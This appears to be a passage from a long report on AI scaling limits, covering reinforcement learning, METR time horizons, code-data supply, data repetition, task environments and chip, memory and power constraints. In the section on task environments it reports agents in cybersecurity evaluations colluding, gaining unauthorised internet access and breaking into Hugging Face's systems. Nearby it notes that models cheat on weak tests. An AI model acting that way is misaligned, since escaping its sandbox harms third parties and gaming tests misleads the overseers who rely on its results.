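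Across a whole benchmark, the problems with very low success rates determine how much extra attempts help. On the puzzle task BoxNet, the Qwen model that Cheng and colleagues started from succeeded in 3.8% of single attempts. With 1,024 attempts per puzzle, it solved 34% of the puzzles. It would have solved practically all of them if they had been equally hard, so on most of the puzzles it failed to solve, its chance per attempt must have been far below one in a thousand.

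Reinforcement learning on maths raised both figures for BoxNet, to 9.9% and 51%. On maths benchmarks, it more often raised the success rate for single attempts and lowered it for 1,024 attempts. To find out why, Cheng and colleagues compared the strategies the models used. In 16 answers to the same question, the original model used 3.24 different strategies on average, and the trained model used 2.66. Training seems to favour strategies that often worked on the training problems, at the expense of rare ones that a few other problems need. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the original model's 16 answers.

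Reinforcement learning can reduce the variety that makes extra attempts worthwhile, so its gains and those from repeated attempts do not simply add up. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the success rate over many attempts rose or fell depending on whether the training included code.

A model can also use more compute on a single attempt by writing out a longer chain of reasoning. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) compares this with increasing reinforcement learning, using charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model, and the later o3. On AIME, a maths competition, about 100 times as much inference compute raised scores from 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised them only from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% that way would take roughly a 10,000-fold increase.

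Ord argues that developers could scale up reinforcement learning with little extra compute because they started with so little of it. If it uses 1% as much compute as the original training on text, a tenfold increase raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the original amount. Once it uses as much as the original training, a tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times that amount. In October 2025 Ord thought the leading companies were close to that point and might get one more tenfold increase for relatively little extra compute. Longer reasoning, by contrast, adds to the developer's costs every time someone uses the model.

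He also estimates how much more reinforcement learning it would take to match the step from one GPT generation to the next, which used about 100 times the training compute. Other researchers had estimated that the equivalent increase in inference compute was about a thousandfold. For reinforcement learning, he doubles the number of tenfold increases from three to six, which gives a millionfold increase that no company could afford.

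The millionfold figure is the weakest part of the argument. It combines two rough conversions, one of which comes mainly from a single company's results on one competition, in charts whose compute axes had no numbers. It also assumes that methods stay the same, but Khatri and colleagues found that better recipes and larger models made reinforcement learning considerably more efficient. There is better support for the claim that continuing with the same recipe requires steeply increasing compute, since the independently fitted curves also show that each further gain requires multiplying the compute.

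### Progress on longer tasks

METR's time horizon is closer to useful work than loss is, since it comes from AI agents attempting software and research tasks.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

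The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks in January. Time horizons have doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut removes about a third of a doubling, so at the faster pace it delays reaching a given horizon by about a month and lengthens a doubling time measured over two years by about four days.

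The shortage of long tasks is a bigger problem. The January update raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the set as "nearly saturated". METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the horizon for 80% reliability was doubling every 4.2 months. The current task set cannot show whether growth in the 50% horizon has since sped up or slowed.

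The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, provides more recent evidence. Epoch AI, the research organisation that builds it, estimates that the best score has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate. The best score went from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. The index therefore shows no slowdown so far, but it does not measure how much extra compute each point took.

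Both measures began rising faster around the time that reinforcement learning for reasoning took off. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, thought that training models to act as agents could give a one-time boost while the easy gains lasted, but that it was more likely to raise the growth rate. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that the older, slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a sizeable share of compute. The continued rise in the Epoch index is some evidence against an early slowdown, but it cannot rule out one that begins when budgets stop growing.

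### Why horizons can grow quickly while returns diminish

Rapid growth in horizons can come from modest improvements in reliability. An agent with a 10% chance of a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work would complete tasks of about 6.6 hours half the time. If the chance were 5%, it would complete tasks of about 13.5 hours half the time. Each halving of the mistake rate roughly doubles the horizon, even if every halving takes many times more compute than the last. If the rate fell to zero, the horizon would be infinite. Kwa and colleagues note that an infinite horizon would not make an AI system arbitrarily capable, since the horizon measures only how long its tasks take people.

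Each doubling of the horizon may also bring fewer new tasks within reach. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates the share of research tasks that AI can do by assuming that task lengths follow a Pareto distribution. Under this assumption, each doubling leaves the same fraction of the remaining tasks out of reach. If that fraction were a half, successive doublings would leave 50%, 25% and 12.5% of all tasks out of reach, and each would add half as many new tasks as the one before.

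The horizon trend also reflects large increases in inputs. Whitfill and colleagues found that from 2018 to 2025, the horizons of OpenAI's models doubled about as often as the company's compute for training and experiments. But OpenAI's methods were also improving, and its staff was growing about 1.6-fold a year, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of compute.

### Separating compute from algorithms

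Whitfill and colleagues used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families to isolate the effect of training compute. Each family contains models of several sizes trained in much the same way, so differences within a family come mainly from compute. They ran METR's tasks on the Llama models, though less carefully than METR normally does, and otherwise estimated horizons from benchmark scores. They found that a 1% increase in training compute lengthened the horizon by about 0.454%, so doubling the compute lengthened it by 37%, and ten times the compute made it 2.8 times as long.

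They then compared this with the historical trend, in which the horizon doubles every seven months, or grows about 3.3-fold a year. With methods fixed, that growth would require training compute to increase roughly 14-fold a year. Compute actually grew about fourfold a year, so better algorithms would account for the remaining factor of about 3.5.

Because these factors multiply, their shares must be calculated on a logarithmic scale. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, the middle of the usual estimate, algorithms account for about 46% of the growth in time horizons. The 95% confidence interval for algorithmic progress is wide, from about 2-fold to 37-fold a year, so the share could be anywhere between 31% and 71%.

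The algorithmic share is also a remainder, so it includes everything other than training compute that lengthened horizons, such as better tools and longer reasoning when the model runs. The same calculation gives strange results for the faster trend since 2024. If horizons double every four months and training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, algorithms would have to improve more than 20-fold a year. With a doubling time of 89 days, they would have to improve more than 100-fold a year. Most direct estimates are near threefold a year. A more likely explanation is that the relationship Whitfill and colleagues measured in older model families does not carry over to models with extensive reinforcement learning.

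In the main model, better algorithms also depend on compute, so a 46% share does not mean that nearly half the growth would continue if compute stopped growing. Even in a version that adds human researchers as an input and lets their numbers keep growing, halving compute growth cuts the horizon's growth by about 45%.

The returns to training compute may be falling faster than these calculations assume. Within the two families, the gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models. This was partly because the larger Llama models had no more training data than the smaller ones, and the fit improved when Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for that. But a curve that allowed the gains to shrink fitted better still. Under OpenAI's spending projections, week-long tasks arrive two years later than on the old trend if the relationship is a straight line, and seven years later if it is curved.

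## Whether the supply of code and training tasks will run out

The earlier calculations assumed an unlimited supply of training code. In the Chinchilla-form fit by Luo and colleagues, the best amount of code grows faster than the best model size as compute rises. If the code runs out, extra compute will improve models less than the formula predicts, unless developers find a substitute.

### How much public code there is

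Luo and colleagues began with 1,217 billion tokens of public GitHub code, from which other researchers had already removed duplicates and low-quality files. They trained on 896 billion of these and left out 321 billion, all HTML and Java. Neither number measures the total stock, which depends on which sources a team searches and what it filters out.

Filtering removed most of the raw data collected for the second version of The Stack, a series of public datasets for training code models. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes how the BigCode research project built this version from Software Heritage, an archive of public source code. The raw files came to 67.5 terabytes. According to the slides *Open code LLMs and Software Heritage*, filtering by licence, removing near-duplicates and selecting programming languages cut this to 2.4 terabytes, or about 775 billion tokens.

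Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, released a third version based on GitHub as it stood in August 2025. Its training subset holds about 4.9 trillion tokens from 173 million repositories (each a collection of one project's files). That is more than five times what Luo and colleagues used.

Much of this growth probably comes from collection and filtering rather than new code. The raw crawl, at 113.7 terabytes, is only 1.7 times the size of the previous one. According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the team crawled GitHub directly instead of drawing on Software Heritage. Its filters kept 14% of the data, compared with less than 4% for the second version. At the earlier retention rate, the new crawl would have yielded only about 1.3 trillion tokens. The two crawls are about two years apart, so if their raw sizes are comparable, public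 code is growing by roughly 30% a year.

Other estimates range more widely. *Common Corpus* (2025), a collection of openly licensed material, contains 283 billion tokens of code from the first two versions of The Stack. Shape of Code's blog post *Obtaining source code for training LLMs* (2024) estimates about 10 trillion tokens. It assumes ten tokens per line, which it says is probably too many. It also starts from the whole Software Heritage archive, including side branches and saved versions of projects that The Stack v2 leaves out, many of which are nearly identical.

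These totals exclude private repositories. An AI developer can train on its own private code or pay other companies for theirs, but outsiders cannot count how much private code exists, and it is probably about as repetitive as public code.

AI already writes most of the code at some companies, so it will add to the volume of new code. It is less clear how much the next model can learn from this code. Code that a model wrote in a single attempt mostly follows patterns the model had already learned, so its successor gains little from training on it. The successor can learn more from code that was corrected by people or after failed tests, because the corrections show where the earlier model went wrong.

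### How much code larger models would need

In the Chinchilla-form fit, the best number of training tokens grows as compute to the power 0.62. This is the model-size exponent, 0.4853, divided by the sum of the model-size and data exponents. The table starts at about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, the budget of the three larger runs that Luo and colleagues trained. Every row after the first extrapolates beyond the range they tested.

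| Compute, relative to the three larger runs | Best model size (billions of parameters) | Best amount of code (trillions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 12 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 28 | 28 |

The largest compute budget would need nearly six times as much code as the training subset of The Stack v3 contains. If training compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, it will rise 1,000-fold in under five years. The optimal amount of code for training would then grow about 2.5-fold a year, far faster than the stock of public code.

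A developer who ran short of code could still use the compute to train a bigger model, but the data term in the formula would stop shrinking. With 0.9 trillion tokens and no repetition, that term stays at about 0.021 regardless of the model's size. The next table extrapolates the formula to a developer with 1,000 times the compute and three different supplies of code.

| Unrepeated code (trillions of tokens) | Model size that uses up the budget (billions of parameters) | Removable loss |
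|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 860 | 0.022 |
| 4.9 | 160 | 0.014 |
| 28 | 28 | 0.012 |

At the starting budget, the removable loss is 0.043. Increasing compute 1,000-fold removes about half of that loss with the smallest supply of code, two-thirds with the middle supply, and nearly three-quarters with as much code as the formula recommends. The shortage also makes the model much more expensive to run, because inference compute rises with the number of parameters.

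The size of the shortage depends on the fitted exponents. With Yang and colleagues' exponents, 1,000 times the compute requires only about five times as many tokens, which The Stack v3 could already supply. Farseer implies even greater demand for tokens than the Chinchilla form. Luo and colleagues have the stronger evidence on how to divide a compute budget between model size and data, but they trained no model on more than 567 billion tokens.

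### Forecasts for human text

Code is only part of a general model's training data, and there is far more ordinary text than code. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, forecast when developers would use up the supply of public human-written text. They estimated that Google's index covers about 250 billion web pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of text each, and that a token is about four bytes. Allowing for uncertainty in each number, they put the total at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% confidence interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

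They then estimated that only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text was good enough to train on, and assumed that training on the same text more than once could multiply its value by up to five. These adjustments gave an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens. The largest training sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 300 trillion in about four years. The paper forecast that developers would fully use the stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028, and sooner if they trained models on more tokens than is compute-optimal.

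Demand for text grows so quickly that even large errors in the estimated stock change the date it runs out only slightly. Twice as much text would delay that date by less than ten months, and ten times as much by about two and a half years. The growth rate of demand matters more, and it could fall for reasons unrelated to data, such as a slowdown in spending on compute.

*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) was too pessimistic in projecting that high-quality language data would run out before 2026. By 2024, other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than curated collections such as books, so much more text counted as usable. The 2026 date is also not a prediction of when progress will stop, because Villalobos and colleagues expect further workarounds, including synthetic data and methods that learn more from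 each token.

In September 2026 Chan and colleagues wrote that internet data was growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. They cite the 2024 forecast, so their claim does not independently confirm it. Demand seems to have kept rising. The model in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) is comparatively small, but its training corpus has about 10.6 trillion tokens, as many as the largest training sets had two years earlier. Part of that corpus is synthetic.

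### Repeating the same data

The easiest remedy is to train on the same data again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models on limited amounts of web text. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes through 44 billion tokens, and another of the same size made one pass through 178 billion. The model trained on less data finished with a loss only 0.5% higher.

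They fitted a formula for how much repeated data is worth:

D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of passes after the first. R* is a fitted constant, about 15 for their data, that sets how quickly repetition loses its value. D′ is the number of fresh tokens that would have been equally useful.

| Passes through the data | Equivalent passes through fresh data |
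|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 32 | 14.1 |
| 64 | 15.8 |
| No limit | 16 |

The first few repeats of the training data are nearly as useful as new data. After sixteen passes, another pass is a little over a third as useful as the same amount of new data, and after sixty-four it adds almost nothing.

If repeated code behaved like repeated web text, seven passes through The Stack v3 would be equivalent to about 29 trillion fresh tokens, enough for the 1,000-fold budget in the earlier table. Repeating the 0.9 trillion tokens that Luo and colleagues used would be equivalent to at most about 14 trillion fresh tokens, however many passes were made.

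Repeating data also changes the best model size. Muennighoff and colleagues trained two models with the same compute on the same 25 billion unique tokens. One had 8.7 billion parameters and trained for about seven passes over the data, and the other had 6.3 billion and trained for nearly ten. The smaller model had the lower loss, 2.359 compared with 2.376. A developer short of code should use extra compute for more passes before building something like the 860-billion-parameter model above.

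Getting the most out of a small dataset still takes a lot of compute. With only 100 million tokens, the team cut the loss by more than half compared with a single compute-optimal pass, but this took around 7,000 times the compute. Too much repetition can also harm a model, and some models that made 44 passes over the data got worse partway through training. The formula doesn't account for this because a developer could stop earlier.

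The main uncertainty is whether these results apply to code, which is more repetitive to begin with. One somewhat reassuring experiment found that removing duplicates from web text left the best number of passes unchanged at 59, although it used a small model and a tiny dataset. Developers have also trained models on repeated code. The StarCoder2 models trained on 3.3 to 4.3 trillion tokens, several times the amount of code left in The Stack v2 after filtering, and Muennighoff and colleagues cite them as a successful example of repetition at that scale.

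### Mixing programming languages

Yang and colleagues compared repeating data from one programming language with adding data from another. They trained each model on 128 billion tokens. Some models trained twice on the same 64 billion tokens of one language, and the rest trained once on those tokens and once on 64 billion tokens of a second language. The team then measured loss on the first language.

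Their published table has many of the losses in the wrong columns. For example, the text gives a loss of 0.718 for Java trained with C#, but the table has this value under Rust. The percentages in the table agree with the text, and matching each loss to its percentage gives these results:

| Language tested | Loss after two passes | Best partner | Loss with that partner | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
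| Python | 0.753 | Java | 0.743 | −1.4% |
| Java | 0.903 | C# | 0.718 | −20.6% |
| JavaScript | 0.542 | Python | 0.513 | −5.5% |
| TypeScript | 0.535 | Python | 0.512 | −4.2% |
| C# | 0.346 | Python | 0.333 | −3.8% |
| Go | 0.433 | Python | 0.412 | −4.8% |
| Rust | 0.395 | JavaScript | 0.379 | −4.2% |

Six of the seven languages did better when trained alongside any other language than with a second pass over their own data. Java slightly helped the seventh, Python, but the other five languages raised its loss by 1% to 3%.

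The large improvement for Java is suspicious. After two passes, Java had the highest loss of all seven languages, although it is among the most predictable under the same study's scaling laws. Every partner language improved it by at least 6%. One poor baseline run could produce this pattern, and the study had only one baseline run per language.

Even the smaller gains are surprising if a second pass is almost as good as new data. In the Chinchilla-form fit from Luo and colleagues, going from 64 billion to 128 billion tokens of entirely new code lowers the loss by about 3%, so adding a different language should not usually beat a second pass by that much. Repetition may be worth less for code than for web text. Alternatively, the partner languages may have been unusually helpful because the training corpus contained matching versions of the same programs. The comparison did not include a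 run with 128 billion unique tokens of one language, which could help decide between these explanations.

Yang and colleagues also used their results to choose how much of each programming language to train on. They trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens of code and 50 billion of text. One received equal amounts of all seven languages, and the other received more of the languages that seemed to benefit most from extra data. The second model scored higher on average at writing and translating programs, so a developer can get somewhat more from a fixed supply of code by dividing it better among languages.

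### Adding ordinary text

Text is much more plentiful than code. To find out whether it could make up for a shortage of code, Luo and colleagues repeated their 117 runs with a mixture of 70% code and 30% text, and again with 30% code and 70% text. They compared models that had seen the same number of code tokens, which gave the models trained on mixtures an advantage because they had also trained on text. The first mixture added 43 text tokens for every 100 code tokens, and the second added 233.

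Despite this extra training, text hurt the larger models. At 0.94 billion parameters, the fitted curves show a lower loss for pure code than for the mixtures at every ratio of code to parameters. The mixtures also stopped improving sooner as scale increased. Luo and colleagues suggest that larger models can learn enough from code alone, so text mainly interferes with learning the code they will be tested on.

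They report the opposite for small models trained on little code. At 32 million parameters, the mixture with 30% text did better than pure code until the model had been trained on nearly 300 code tokens per parameter. At 173 million parameters, the advantage had almost disappeared. But both results come from extending the fitted curves to models smaller than any they trained. The 173-million-parameter model is just below the range of the experiments, and the 32-million-parameter model is about a sixth the size of the smallest they trained. The evidence that text helps small models is therefore less direct than the evidence that it harms larger ones. Still, Hernandez and colleagues found in 2021 that earlier training on text helped most when Python was scarce, which makes a benefit for small datasets plausible.

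These experiments measured only how well models predict code. A programming assistant also has to understand requests in English, so developers have reasons to include text even if it slightly raises the loss on code.

### Synthetic code

Models can also write new training material. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists five kinds made from real repositories: code reviews, questions and answers about the code, rewritten versions, step-by-step explanations in dialogue, and translations into other programming languages. In the main phase of training, the model was trained three times on the real code and twice on the synthetic code, for a total of about 2.1 trillion tokens including repeats.

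The *Mellum2 Technical Report* describes a similar collection, with additions such as generated tests and task descriptions. Mellum2's developers found that synthetic code complemented real code well, particularly in smaller mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. They think varied data is especially important for such models.

Synthetic versions of existing programs can teach a model how code relates to English and how the same idea looks in another language, but they are less useful if the shortage is of new ideas. Luo and colleagues argue that code models need so much data because new uses are rare in ordinary code, and ten rewrites of the same sorting function would not supply any. They recommend training more often on complex code instead of just collecting more. Their runs excluded synthetic code, so their exponents do not show how much it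 would help.

Yang and colleagues' comparison of shuffled and paired program files suggests that the gains from translated code can be uneven. In 7-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens, pairing raised the average score on MultiPL-E, a test of writing programs in several languages, from 32.5% to 33.8%. All of that increase came from Java, which rose from 14.6% to 32.3%. The average for the other four languages fell from 36.9% to 34.2%, with Python dropping from 34.2% to 26.2%.

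### Tasks with automatic tests

A model that only rewrites existing code gets no reliable signal of whether the result works. Reinforcement learning provides one by running the code against tests. Chan and colleagues credit this method, together with synthetic data, for much of the recent progress in maths and coding. The model can generate as many attempts as the developer can afford, so good tasks are now the scarce input, rather than code to imitate.

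Each task needs an environment, a software setup where the model can work and a program can check the result. For a coding task, this usually means a copy of a project, the software it depends on, a description of what to change, and tests the model cannot see. Public repositories contain plenty of raw material for tasks. A developer can take a past bug fix, restore the project to its state before the fix, and ask the model to fix the bug. But old projects often depend on software that is hard to install, and many have few tests or none.

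Tasks also become less useful for training as models learn to solve them reliably. Suppose a training method compares sixteen attempts at the same task. If all of them pass or all of them fail, the model learns nothing from the comparison. A task that the model solves half the time almost always produces a mixture of passes and failures, but a task it solves 99% or 1% of the time does so in only 15% of cases. Developers therefore have to keep replacing easy tasks with harder ones.

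Harder tasks tend to be longer, which makes them more expensive to build and run. People have to specify the work, check that it is possible and write tests that cover it. METR is already short of long tasks for its measurements. During training, the model may have to work for a long time before a test can score a single attempt.

Environments also need strong isolation. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to complete cybersecurity evaluations separately communicated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access and broke into Hugging Face's systems. This happened during testing, but training environments for similar work need the same isolation.

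### Faulty tests and work without tests

Errors in the tests do more damage as tasks get harder. Suppose the tests accept 2% of incorrect solutions. If the model solves a task correctly in half its attempts, about 2% of the solutions that pass are wrong. If it succeeds only 5% of the time, more than a quarter of them are wrong, and at 1%, about two-thirds are. Training would then mostly reward incorrect solutions. When tests reject correct solutions, training discourages the model from using approaches that work.

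Models can also exploit weak tests on purpose, and Chan and colleagues note that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks. Even a solution written without cheating may pass the tests without being good enough for real use. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Whitfill, Wu and colleagues, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*. SWE-bench is a set of problems from real software projects, and the title refers to AI-written changes that pass its tests but that project maintainers would not accept. Tests rarely measure whether other programmers can understand a change or whether it will cause trouble later.

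It is still uncertain how far training on checkable tasks helps with other work. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, reinforcement learning on maths also improved results on a puzzle task, but its effect on competitive programming depended on whether the training included code. Chan and colleagues think the key question about data is how broadly such gains extend. They expect this kind of training to work well for AI research, because agents can quickly change a program, run it and see whether it performs better. In biology, useful feedback may require slow and costly experiments.

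AI can help build the environments too. Chan and colleagues list better synthetic data and training environments among the software advances that automated researchers could produce. An agent might set up old projects, write missing tests and look for ways to cheat those tests, which would remove much of the human labour. But a model that writes both the solutions and the tests can make the same mistake in each, so developers still need an independent check. They also need enough compute to run every attempt, and many attempts fail.

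## How chips, memory, power and training time limit compute

Repeating data, writing synthetic code and running many attempts at coding tasks all use extra compute to make up for scarce data. But compute is scarce too, because it depends on chip factories, data centers and power supplies that take years to build.

The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, and the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of about 5.2-fold a year, so roughly three-quarters of the increase (on a logarithmic scale) came from higher spending and the rest from better chips.

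The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Training compute can outgrow chip supply for a while if developers use a larger share of the chips or train for longer, but both have limits.

### Money

Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to invest $720–740 billion over the year. Not all of this goes to AI, but most of Google's share, for example, pays for servers and data centres.

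The growth of new computing power depends on both spending and chip prices. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts growth in capital spending by the four big cloud companies at about 70% a year. If each dollar also buys 49% more performance each year, new computing power grows about 2.5-fold a year, which matches the growth in chip sales. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027, about 37% more than in 2026. By the same calculation, new computing power would then grow only about twofold, or 1.5-fold if spending stayed flat.

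Amazon and Google have told investors that they will spend considerably more in 2027, but paying for it is getting harder. The four companies' combined free cash flow (the cash left after investment) was $62 billion over the last twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that only Microsoft had positive cash flow in the third quarter, and that the four companies lost $900 billion in market value in one day after announcing their results. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America forecast that capital spending by the large cloud companies could reach $1,163 billion in 2027 and leave them about $163 billion short of cash.

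Money is not the only constraint. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity.

### Chip factories

TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the processors for the leading AI chip designers. In remarks quoted by SemiWiki, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production. A factory that TSMC approved at the end of 2026 would therefore reach full production between late 2029 and late 2031.

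TSMC plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026), about 50% more than in 2025. It has nearly 25 construction projects under way, according to 张's report on its October earnings call, *台积电法说会* (2026). Its second factory in Arizona should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned. Another factory, in Taiwan, should follow in the first half of 2028 and will use the 3-nanometre process needed for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

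AI companies can also get more processors by outbidding other customers. In 2024 and 2025, the four leading US designers of AI chips used about 11% of the world's most advanced processor manufacturing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Phones, personal computers and other products used the rest. If the four doubled their use each year and capacity stayed fixed, they would need all of it in just over three years. Epoch AI expects this capacity to become a more serious constraint over the next few years.

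Packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity during 2025 and the shortage eased, although the four designers still take 80–85% of the supply. Some bottlenecks can therefore clear within about a year.

### Memory

The main bottleneck then moved to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Newer chips need much more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, twice as much as the H200.

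In October 2026 Samsung said that the memory shortage would get worse in 2027 and continue into 2028. It also said that it had already sold all the HBM4, its current generation of high-bandwidth memory, that it will make in 2027. According to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026), the company's explanation is that future generations will have larger chips with more layers of metal, so each chip will take up more manufacturing capacity. Samsung has increased its investment but does not expect to produce more.

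SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030. It has long-term agreements covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Ganglani's *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (2026). It plans to spend at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) on capacity in 2026, up from about 30 trillion won in 2025. But new plants take a long time to build, and a $13 billion plant is not due to open until 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026).

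Memory makers have a reason to predict shortages, since investors like the prospect of high prices. Their customers' behaviour is better evidence of shortages. Some have signed long contracts and reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines.

Still, memory makers have often built too much capacity after a shortage. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) describes investors' fears that this will happen again, and *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also raises the risk of overcapacity. A glut caused by new factories would make compute cheaper. If a collapse in AI spending caused the glut, memory would be plentiful but developers would have less money to buy chips.

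The shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) affects running models as well as training them. Epoch AI notes that running a model often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it can calculate. The shortage therefore limits how many automated programmers and researchers a company can run.

### Data centres and power

A data centre that uses a gigawatt of power, enough for roughly a million US homes, takes about two years to build. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If no other site overtakes Hyperion before then, the capacity of the largest site will have grown only a little more than twofold a year.

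Existing sites can support much larger training runs. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. At a third of that speed, all of Colossus 2 could perform about 1.2 × 10^28 operations in nine months, about 24 times as many as Grok 4 needed. That equals about two years of fivefold annual growth. Since xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, a single site of this size could sustain the trend until roughly mid-2027, but only if the developer used it for nothing else.

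Power is harder to scale. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. This capacity roughly tripled each year while its compute grew about fourfold, so more efficient chips supplied only a small part of the growth. OpenAI expects to reach the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027. If its capacity kept tripling every year, it would reach about 460 gigawatts by the end of 2030, close to the average electricity use of the United States.

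That is not going to happen, so either chip efficiency will have to improve much faster or growth in compute will have to slow. Local electricity supply can cause delays much sooner. A data centre can't run without a grid connection or its own generators, and new power stations and transmission lines often take longer to build than the data centre.

### How long a training run can last

Developers can also get more compute from the same chips by training for longer. Epoch AI found that training runs for the largest models have lengthened by about 40% a year since 2020. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that developers will reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

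The limit exists because chips and methods keep improving. Suppose a developer wants a model ready by a certain date. Starting earlier allows more training time, but the developer has to start with older chips and methods. Epoch AI assumes that chip performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year and algorithms threefold. A run that starts a year later then gets about 4.05 times as much from each day of training. For a run that lasts d years, the total benefit is proportional to:

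d / 4.05^d

This is highest when d is 1/ln(4.05), or 0.71 years (about 8.6 months). An 18-month run would achieve about 30% less than a nine-month run, while a six-month run would achieve about 94% of the maximum. Faster software progress makes very long runs less worthwhile. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, the best length would fall to less than five months.

Once runs stop getting longer, training compute will grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers add chips faster. They could do this by building data centres more quickly or spreading a run across several sites. Chan and colleagues also mention the option of continuing to improve an existing model after its main training run instead of starting again.

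### What slower growth would mean for code models

In the scaling law that Luo and colleagues fitted, halving a code model's removable loss takes about 43 times the compute. If training compute grows g-fold a year, a 43-fold increase takes ln(43)/ln(g) years. If better algorithms also triple the effectiveness of each operation every year, the time falls to ln(43)/ln(3g) years.

| Growth in training compute per year | Years with fixed methods | Years with threefold efficiency gains |
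|---|---|---|
| Fivefold (trend since 2020) | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 3.6-fold (runs stop getting longer) | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 2.5-fold (growth in AI chip sales) | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| Twofold | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| None | Never | 3.4 |

If training methods stay fixed, slowing compute growth from fivefold to twofold a year adds about three years to the time needed to halve the removable loss. The same slowdown adds only about eight months if methods become three times as efficient each year.

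Those figures assume that efficiency gains continue when compute growth slows, which is uncertain because many improved methods may help mainly in larger training runs. If efficiency and compute each doubled only once a year, the halving would take 2.7 years.

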